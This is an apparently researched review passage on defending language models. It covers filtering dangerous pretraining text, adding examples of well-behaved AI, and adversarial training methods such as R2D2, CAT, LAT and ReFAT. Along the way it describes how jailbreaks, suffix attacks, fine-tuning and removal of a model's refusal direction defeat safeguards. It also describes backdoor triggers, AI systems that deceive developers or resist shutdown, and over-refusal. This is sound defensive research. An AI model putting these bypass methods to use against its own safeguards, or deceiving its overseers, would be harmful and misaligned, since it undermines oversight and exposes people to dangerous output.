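The strongest case for removal concerns a different kind of text, the kind that teaches a model dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Fine-tuning usually undoes such a model's safeguards within a few hundred steps. The researchers reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to bring out knowledge the model had never acquired.

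To represent dangerous knowledge, they used facts about virology and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 papers on these subjects and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the stricter of two versions, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining set. In the other, they used a classifier to recheck flagged documents for the last 50 billion tokens of training and restored about half of them. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

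On multiple-choice questions about the removed subjects, the model with the milder filter scored 33.9% and the unfiltered model scored 43.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Part of the remaining margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they tested each answer separately, without showing the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 45.7% to 44.7%.

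O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers from which they had drawn the list of terms. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

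The attack took little computing power in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The papers and test questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to assemble, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

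Removing harmful text from the training data doesn't stop a model from using the same information when someone puts it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could presumably do the same with anything it can find online. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

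O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting the biology papers, replacing facts with plausible falsehoods, and trained a model on the result. They hoped that this model would be even harder to teach the correct facts than one that had never seen them. It was not, and on several tests the false papers raised the model's score. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the model enough vocabulary to guess better.

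### Removing single tokens

Deleting a whole document to remove one dangerous sentence can also discard pages of harmless text. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in their experiment on medicine. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens in context, so "virus" is marked in an article about influenza but not in one about computers. In one version, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank symbol replaces them in the input.

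The second version worked best. Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation would be as bad at predicting medical text as their largest filtered model. For document filtering, the figure was 30 times less. The 7,000 figure looks like an extrapolation, because their models spanned roughly two orders of magnitude of computation and a model trained with 7,000 times less would be smaller than any they describe. The ranking is better supported, because token filtering also preserved more knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

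Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge, but this share fell much faster for models treated with a standard method for deleting knowledge after training. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge in the token-filtered model as in the model treated with that method.

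Rathi and Radford found that refusals improved when they filtered tokens, but not when they filtered whole documents. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse questions about one and not the other.

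### Propensity and knowledge

Removing harmful pages made the models of Maini and colleagues comply with harmful requests more often, while removing biology text made the models of O'Brien and colleagues safer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this apparent conflict arises because the first experiment concerns propensities and the second concerns knowledge. A propensity is a tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, and it requires no exact information. Knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small part of its training data. They think exposure to harmful text can help a model control its propensities, whereas removal works for knowledge.

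A simple product shows why both matter. If a useful harmful answer requires the model to comply and also to be right, then

$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

Training on refusal dialogues and tagging harmful text both make a model less likely to try to produce harmful output. Filtering biology text out of the training data makes the model less likely to succeed if it does try, but putting a biology paper in the prompt raises its chance of success again. Filtering has little effect on a model's ability to write insults, because almost any model can write one whatever its training data.

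O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and they ran a small test of it. They attacked two of the 1.7-billion-weight models from *Safety Pretraining*, one standard and one trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers and considerably more vulnerable to prompts that begin with examples of compliance. So filtering for general harm did not give the lasting protection that filtering for biology had. However, the two experiments differ in model size, post-training and type of filter, as well as in what the filter removed.

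In the work on medicine, filtering succeeded even though the subject is broad and comes up all over the web. This suggests that precision matters more than rarity, although O'Brien and colleagues mention both. In a looser parallel, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on no unsafe images still produced them, at a rate of 23.1% when the training images were real photographs. Its favoured explanation is that a model can compose an unsafe picture from individually safe parts. A language model can produce an insult in the same way, but it is much less likely to assemble a correct laboratory protocol by accident.

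But "propensity" covers both what a model does by default and how easily someone can change that, and the experiments measure these separately. In the 4chan experiment, the clean model was less toxic until the researchers intervened, and Longpre and colleagues also found that heavy filtering produced the least toxic text. Removing harmful text can therefore reduce a model's bad tendencies but leave it harder to correct.

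To test this directly, researchers could pretrain four models of the same size, one on all the text, one without toxic text, one without a specific body of knowledge, and one without either. They would replace the removed text with equal amounts of neutral text, give all four models the same post-training, and measure willingness to comply and accuracy of answers separately under the same attacks. If the hypothesis is right, removing the knowledge should lower accuracy without making the model more willing to comply, and removing the toxic text should make unwanted behaviour easier to bring out. If removing the knowledge also made the model more willing, that would be evidence against the distinction between the two kinds of text. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

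### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied a propensity for which removal did help. The web contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model may learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed most text about AI, favourable or not, from one model's training data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

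They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the bad action, such as deceiving its developers. Some questions came from articles whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had held back.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
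|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The article questions overstate this result, because each had on average about 2,800 training documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar scenario. The textbook questions do not have this problem, and the proportional gain on them was just as large.

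A model that picks at random between two options makes the bad choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows little preference for good or bad behaviour. Adding extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, which is close to chance. These base models may have had no settled tendency until training on the good examples gave them one.

The effect survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this to the 4chan result, because in both cases a model trained on more bad behaviour seemed to respond better to correction.

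Good examples also worked when they were added only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, about 1% of the total. After post-training, the model trained this way made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. The method lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four points, and it did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful answers. Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

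In many of the documents Tice and colleagues added, the AI considers the bad action and decides against it. The rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining* likewise present harmful material along with a reason to reject it. In both experiments, this worked better than removing harmful text. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with an equal amount of added text in which the AI behaves badly. It made the bad choice 51% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The AI's choice in the text therefore mattered, not just exposure to the subject. The comparison does not show whether mentioning the bad action helped, since the good examples might have worked just as well without it.

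These results require a small change to the hypothesis about propensities and knowledge. Removing text about AI reduced a bad propensity, though less than good examples did. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the harmful text.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers mostly filter out harmful text, but they disclose little about how they do it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

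Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion weights, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of curated data. On average across several categories of harm, the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the finished model, so they do not show how much the choice of pretraining text contributed.

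Companies may find it easiest to agree on removing the most extreme material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, because such filters are easy to pass on and no developer gains from having that content in its training data.

Less extreme text is harder to sort. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits pretraining filters and the classifiers that screen chatbot conversations. All four filters kept a sentence with health advice that two of the three classifiers labelled unsafe. One annotator wanted to keep it for the sake of people with the condition it addresses. The filters also let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets. A developer who switched to the stricter classifiers would remove the advice along with the advertisement.

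## How is adversarial training carried out on a language model?

Adversarial training needs fresh attacks on the particular model being trained, whereas filtering or rewriting pretraining text requires no knowledge of how people attack models. In the earliest methods, searching for these attacks took nearly all the computing time. Later methods made the search much faster, and one group dropped it. Most of this work dates from 2024 and used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the success rates below are historical and don't show how current systems perform.

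### Attacks made of text

The oldest source of attacks is human testers. Before releasing a model, companies had them look for prompts that drew out harmful answers, then used the results to improve its safety training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that testers cannot write nearly enough prompts to cover what a model may encounter. They also mention an earlier group that trained a model on a fixed set of attack prompts, with disappointing results. A fixed set leaves out the inner search of the min-max problem, so the model can learn to refuse those prompts and remain just as easy to attack with new ones.

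Mazeika and colleagues therefore searched for new attacks during training. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), changes the text of the prompt. It starts with a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful answer that the search tries to bring out. At each training step, the algorithm draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five rounds of the standard suffix search on each. Every round swaps tokens to make the harmful answer more probable. The weights then change to reduce the loss

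$$L_{\text{R2D2}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(h \mid x')\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here $x'$ is the attack prompt, $h$ the harmful answer and $r$ a fixed refusal. The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The last term keeps the model useful by training it on an ordinary request $x_u$ and a helpful answer $y_u$.

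The pool saves computation because R2D2 continues each search from where it last stopped. A full suffix search took about 20 minutes per prompt on an A100, a high-end processor of the time. The training run had 500 steps with eight prompts each, so starting every search from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours. The whole run took 128 processor-hours, or 16 hours on eight processors. To keep the attacks varied, the algorithm also resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps.

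Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open base model. Optimised suffixes then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models at the time. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, while a comparable version of Mistral scored 6.5. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the suffix search, such as automated rewriting. The researchers concluded that developers might need to train on several kinds of attack.

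### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of this design but changed how the attack is found. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* describes CAT and the earlier method as the same optimisation problem, except that CAT uses perturbed embeddings in place of attack prompts.

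To make the harmful answer as probable as possible, the inner loop follows the gradient and repeats the step

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \delta + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(h \mid x + \delta)\big)$$

ten times, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The perturbation of each token has to stay within 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce

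$$L_{\text{CAT}} = \log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The following table traces one update, using invented numbers. The values for whole answers are so low because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

| Stage | Harmful answer | Refusal | Ordinary answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
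| Before the attack | −30 | −2 | −40 | 12 |
| After the inner search | −12 | −9 | −40 | 37 |
| After the weight update, same perturbation | −14 | −7 | −40.5 | 33.5 |
| After a new search on the new weights | −12.5 | −8 | −40.5 | 36 |

Before the attack, the refusal is $e^{28}$ times as probable as the harmful answer, or more than a trillion to one. The inner search cuts this ratio to $e^{3}$, or about 20 to one. The weight update raises it to about 1,100 to one and makes the ordinary answer slightly less probable. A new search then finds a different perturbation that lowers the ratio to about 90 to one. This is still higher than 20 to one, but most of the apparent gain applied only to the old perturbation. Training repeats the cycle hundreds of times so that these small gains add up.

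CAT's term for the harmful answer, unlike R2D2's, keeps falling without limit as that answer becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs to stop training from pushing either safety term too far. They also tried R2D2's version, but couldn't find settings that made a model both robust and somewhat useful. This may be because R2D2's term hardly changes once the harmful answer is improbable. Its slope with respect to the log-probability is $p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is the probability of the whole answer, the slope at a log-probability of −12 is about 0.000006, compared with 1 in CAT.

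#### Does protection carry over to real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether CAT also protects against text attacks, using 40 harmful requests on five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. CAT made all five more robust on average. Automated rewriting succeeded on 4 of the 40 requests (10%) against Zephyr 7B after CAT, compared with 16 (40%) against R2D2, which has the same base. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But automated rewriting still often worked on two of the other models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B.

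The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models with the same kind of loss but no perturbations, and it became no more robust, so the gain came from the attacks and not just from extra training to refuse. They report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. That p-value is consistent with only four data points, so the correlation is weak evidence that one kind of attack can substitute for the other.

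The saving in computation is much better established. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Finding one attack took 2,570 of these passes with R2D2 and 20 with CAT. One weight update took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and about 3 seconds with CAT on a single A100 GPU. The saving for a whole training run is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues report a factor of 299, but they count 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500, which would bring the factor closer to 75.

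#### Refusing a style of request

Ordinary conversations in the training data do not fully prevent over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. It refused the harmless request "Tell me a story", but when they asked politely, it answered that request and some harmful ones.

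Standard tests missed this because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. The R2D2 model looked robust in tests with the template and capable in tests without it. When the researchers put 40 harmless commands in the template, the CAT models refused far fewer of them than the R2D2 model did. But the researchers saw the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models.

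### Keeping a model useful without ordinary conversations

Training on ordinary conversations can itself change a model, for instance by pulling its answers toward the style of those conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore designed a variant that doesn't need them, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). It uses the same attack as CAT, but its outer loss resembles that of direct preference optimisation.

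Define the margin $m$ as the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. Let $m_\delta$ be the margin of the model in training, under attack, and $m_0$ the margin of the original model without an attack. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(m_\delta - m_0 - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ is a setting chosen by the developer. In the invented example, $m_0$ is 28 and the attack reduces the margin to 3. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is a margin of 30, slightly better than the original model achieves when nobody is attacking it. If the margin goes above 30, the loss starts to rise again. The model therefore has no incentive to make refusals ever more probable, which helps to preserve its other behaviour.

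CAPO lowered scores on standard tests no more than CAT did, and models trained with it resisted automated rewriting considerably better. On Phi-3-mini, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the 40 requests, though with so few requests the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Larger perturbations or a smaller $\beta$ made models more robust but less useful, and the most extreme settings produced models that were very robust but otherwise useless. With one large step instead of ten small ones, CAPO made models similarly robust but slightly less useful.

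### Perturbing the hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed activations deeper in the network than the embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. They wanted to protect against failures that developers had not thought of. They reasoned that later layers represent an input as more abstract concepts, so a small perturbation there may cause a failure that few inputs would reveal. They did not expect real attackers to have access to those layers.

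Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits a model into a part $f$ that computes the activations at some layer and a part $g$ that turns them into an output:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the usual min-max problem, except that the perturbation, of size at most $\epsilon$, is applied to the activations instead of the input. This version is untargeted, meaning the search pushes the model away from the right answer $y_i$ without aiming at any particular wrong one. The search also keeps each activation within the range seen in the current batch, so the model does not train on states unlike any it would normally reach. The training examples come from the model's ordinary task, so the same loss that makes it robust also maintains its performance.

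Casper and colleagues first gave their models backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a specific trigger in the input sets off. They then trained the models further on clean data, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or, as a control, random perturbations of the same size. On images, LAT gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training. It improved the overall trade-off by 68% more than perturbing pixels did. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, LAT's advantage over perturbing embeddings was only about 1%.

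Those text results are weak evidence that deeper perturbations are better for language models. The researchers chose the layer by trial and error, and in the text classifier they settled on a fairly early one, layer 3 of 24. In some settings, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a language model respond more strongly to its backdoor trigger. Adversarial training does not teach a model to suppress a hidden behaviour if the attacks never set it off.

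### Aiming at a known failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the perturbation at a specific bad output instead. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The inner loop minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_\theta(h \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

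and the outer loop minimises the same expression with $h$ and $r$ exchanged. The perturbation applies only to the tokens of the request. Perturbing four layers spread through the network, each with its own size limit, usually worked better than perturbing one.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried two ways to keep the model useful. With Llama 2, they trained on ordinary conversations, as in CAT. With Llama 3, they penalised the model when its next-token probabilities on those conversations moved away from the original model's. They found the penalty generally worked better. They suspect that training a capable model to imitate mediocre conversations makes it worse, whereas the penalty only keeps it close to the original.

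#### Attacks on refusals

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The version with targeted LAT also trained on embedding perturbations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated rewriting | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
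| Optimised prompt (older method) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example exchanges plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but it made the model more vulnerable to automated rewriting. Adding the perturbations reduced the remaining successful attacks by half or more. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, though the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. There is no version of Llama 3 with embedding perturbations alone, so these figures do not show how much the hidden layers contributed. The researchers made that comparison on Llama 2, where the combination was the most robust on average.

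Absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge here too. Under a different automated judge, automated rewriting succeeded against the original Llama 3 54.0% of the time, rather than 8.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the methods compared similarly under both judges. Aiming the perturbation mattered most against optimised suffixes and attacks that write the start of the answer, where untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT. Against most other attacks, untargeted LAT did about as well or slightly worse.

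On Llama 2, targeted LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, while using more than 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer processor-hours. Counting passes exaggerates the difference in compute because a processor can run many of the suffix search's passes in parallel.

#### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Targeted LAT can also remove a backdoor when the developer knows roughly what it does but not what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which other researchers had planted triggers that switch off refusals. They trained each model with direct preference optimisation to prefer harmless answers, with and without hidden-layer perturbations meant to elicit harmful ones. An automated scorer then rated the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

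With the trigger present, one model scored −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. The LAT-trained model scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the backdoor still had some effect. On another model, LAT raised the score from −4.6 only to about zero. Without LAT, preference training helped little in most cases and made one backdoor stronger. If the trigger never occurs in training, ordinary preference training has no harmful behaviour to correct, but LAT's perturbation can produce that behaviour without the trigger.

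The researchers also applied LAT to unlearning, in which a developer tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. The original model scored 62.5% on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology. A standard method, which trains the model to make texts on the subject less probable, reduced this to 37.4%. When they added perturbations during training that were designed to bring the knowledge back, the score fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

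Much of the knowledge was still recoverable, so LAT seems to have hidden it better without removing it. After up to 20 training steps on the same two texts, the score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across all the unlearning experiments, this retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. That is an improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far more training than two texts, at 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

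### Removing the refusal direction

CAT and LAT still run about ten extra forward and backward passes for every training step. Yu and colleagues' refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) avoids nearly all of these passes by using a perturbation that requires no search. It removes the model's refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway.

At each layer, the algorithm takes this direction to be the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, at the last token of the request, and scales it to a vector $\hat r$ of length one. For a harmful request with activation vector $h$, the model then continues with

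$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

The product $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction. The subtraction sets this component to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In two dimensions, if the refusal direction is horizontal, the point (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The direction shifts as the weights change, so the algorithm recomputes it every four training steps from 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless requests. It removes the direction on a random share of the harmful requests and processes the rest normally. The outer loop makes refusals of harmful requests more probable, whether or not the direction was removed. It also makes helpful answers to ordinary requests more probable, with the direction left in place. To limit over-refusal, Yu and colleagues added 150 harmless requests that look dangerous, together with suitable answers.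 Users run the finished model without removing the direction.

#### Why one fixed perturbation can stand in for many attacks

Yu and colleagues chose this perturbation because they found that successful attacks have a similar effect on activations. For each of four kinds of attack (optimised suffixes, automated rewriting, a genetic search over prompts, and prompts written by people), they measured how the average activation moved when a harmful request was turned into a successful attack. In all three models, it moved opposite to the refusal direction, far more closely than chance would explain, so the model represented the attack prompts more like harmless ones.

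A causal test gave stronger evidence. Researchers reran the successful attack prompts while holding the refusal signal at its usual level for harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, and the quality of the models' text did not suffer. So weakening this signal seems necessary for these attacks to succeed, at least on these models.

They also claim that removing the direction comes close to the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction from each layer with 99 random directions of the same length. In the last few layers, the refusal direction reduced the model's preference for refusing more than almost any of the random ones. But 99 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to include a damaging one. A proper test would use gradients to search for the worst perturbation, as LAT does.

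#### Results and cost

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. In the table, the columns for the three models show averages over the four kinds of text attack. The last column shows results against an attacker who has the weights and removes the refusal direction.

| Training | Passes per step, forward + backward | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Direction removed, Llama 3 8B |
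|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 1 + 1 | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 + 6 | 12.4% | 27.2% | – | 43.9% |
| CAT | 11 + 11 | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 11 + 11 | 9.0% | – | – | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 + 1 | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 10.4% |

ReFAT has the lowest average attack success rate for every model, but on Llama 3 the differences between it, CAT and LAT are small. The two weakest attacks lower that average. On the original Llama 3, both succeeded less often than simply asking (10.4%). Optimised suffixes alone succeeded less often against LAT (9.1%) and CAT (11.8%) than against ReFAT (13.3%). The LAT model, which Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, was also trained on different data.

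ReFAT's lead is clearer on Mistral, and most of it comes from automated rewriting attacks, which succeeded 21.8% of the time against ReFAT and 45.7% against CAT. ReFAT's success in the last column is less surprising, because the model had trained on exactly that attack. ReFAT also caused no more over-refusal than plain refusal training. With either method, the Mistral model answered 88.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 83.6% for CAT and 80.0% for R2D2.

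Yu and colleagues say ReFAT uses 1,700 times less compute than R2D2 and 10 times less than CAT or LAT. The 1,700 figure matches a count of forward passes only. Including backward passes gives factors of about 1,030 for R2D2 and 9 for CAT or LAT. ReFAT needs only half a forward pass more per step than ordinary refusal training.

Some optimised suffixes still worked on the ReFAT model. In several cases, the suffix had made the model switch to Italian or very casual English. The harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were in standard English, so the direction may not capture how the model represents harm in other kinds of language. Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied requests. CAT and LAT have an advantage here because they search for the worst perturbation, which would not depend on the choice of requests.

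### Training fewer weights

By 2026, the search needed so little computation that researchers were trying to reduce the computation in the rest of the procedure. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* starts from LAT with eight search steps, which use about two thirds of the computation. It applies to language models that classify text, such as content filters, under attacks that add a suffix.

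The outer loop leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions in the activation space. The correction replaces the current values along those directions, $Rh$, with new ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training changes only $R$, $W$ and $b$, which together amount to 0.0118% of the model's weights. The loss adds the classification error under attack to the error on clean text, which is included to keep the classifier accurate in normal use.

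The correction worked much better when applied to a window of tokens at the end of the text than to the last token alone. Some earlier work with such corrections changed only the last token, from which the model produces its answer. But each layer's attention mechanism copies information between tokens, so a perturbation of the tokens just before the last one can reach it in the next layer, after the correction. The researchers prove that correcting only the last token cannot in general block this, and they found the same in their tests. The correction also had to be applied in an early or middle layer, because it was mostly ineffective in a late one.

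To reduce computation in the inner loop, the researchers search for the perturbation on a reduced copy of the model and apply it to the full one. They score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss. A high score means the neuron is active and changing it would affect the loss. Dropping the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores cut the computation per training step by about 20%, and the perturbations still worked on the full model.

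Together, the two changes reduce the computation per step by an average of 29.6% compared with standard LAT, with what the researchers call a moderate loss of robustness. This saving is small next to the earlier move from suffix search to embeddings, which cut the computation for each attack by a factor of about 128. A developer maintaining many classifiers might care more about the number of trained weights, since each correction is tiny and can share the same underlying model. It is unclear whether the method would also work for refusals in a chatbot, which has to stay safe over a whole answer, while a classifier only has to get one label right.

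## Which adversarial examples and target answers teach a model most?

Faster searches made adversarial training practical, but developers still have to choose which prompts the search starts from and what answer the model learns to give. Several groups have tested these choices on open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Models seem to learn much more from varied, effective and freshly generated attacks than from a fixed list. The usual tests seem to overstate how much a model learns from training on a single stock refusal.

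### Two ways to miss an attack

Hu and colleagues divide the errors of adversarial training into two kinds. Suppose the training data contain a harmful request in plain English. The inner search may fail to find the worst perturbation near that request. Even if the search succeeds, people may make the same request in ways that are far from anything in the training data.

Let $\ell_\theta(x,h)$ be the loss under the worst perturbation near the prompt $x$, where $h$ is the harmful answer. Training reduces the first of these averages, but safety in use depends on the second:

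$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,h_i) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{all}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,h)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of natural prompts paired with harmful answers. A better search makes each $\ell_\theta$ more accurate but doesn't add the prompts missing from the sum. If a request has 100 common phrasings and the model is safe only around the five it trained on, $R_{\text{train}}$ can be close to zero while $R_{\text{all}}$ stays high.

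Attacks also differ in how well they transfer between models. An optimised suffix is text that nobody would write, and it exploits the quirks of one model. A natural prompt that tends to come before a harmful answer should work on many models, because they have all learned from much the same text. Hu and colleagues generated natural prompts against Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. The prompts transferred considerably better than optimised suffixes did.

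### Rewording and perturbing the same request

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, had already tried to widen the range of starting points for perturbations. They used a language model to reword each harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. In about half of the training batches, they perturbed the embeddings of the reworded request. In the rest, they perturbed those of the original request, as in continuous adversarial training (CAT).

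They also used a stricter measure than most earlier work. An attacker can try several methods, so they counted a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeded, including simply asking. The table shows the share of 40 requests that the attacks broke.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Perturbed embeddings only (CAT) | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% | 70.0% |
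| Both, on separate examples | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Both, on the same examples (MixAT) | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| MixAT plus optimised suffixes | 7.5% | 15.0% |

CAT and training on reworded requests protect against different attacks. Training on reworded requests alone cut the success rate of similar rewordings to 2.5% on both Zephyr and Llama 3, but optimised suffixes still worked more than half the time. CAT cut the success rate of suffixes to 12.5% on Zephyr and 7.5% on Llama 3, but one form of automated rewriting still succeeded on 55% and 70% of requests, respectively.

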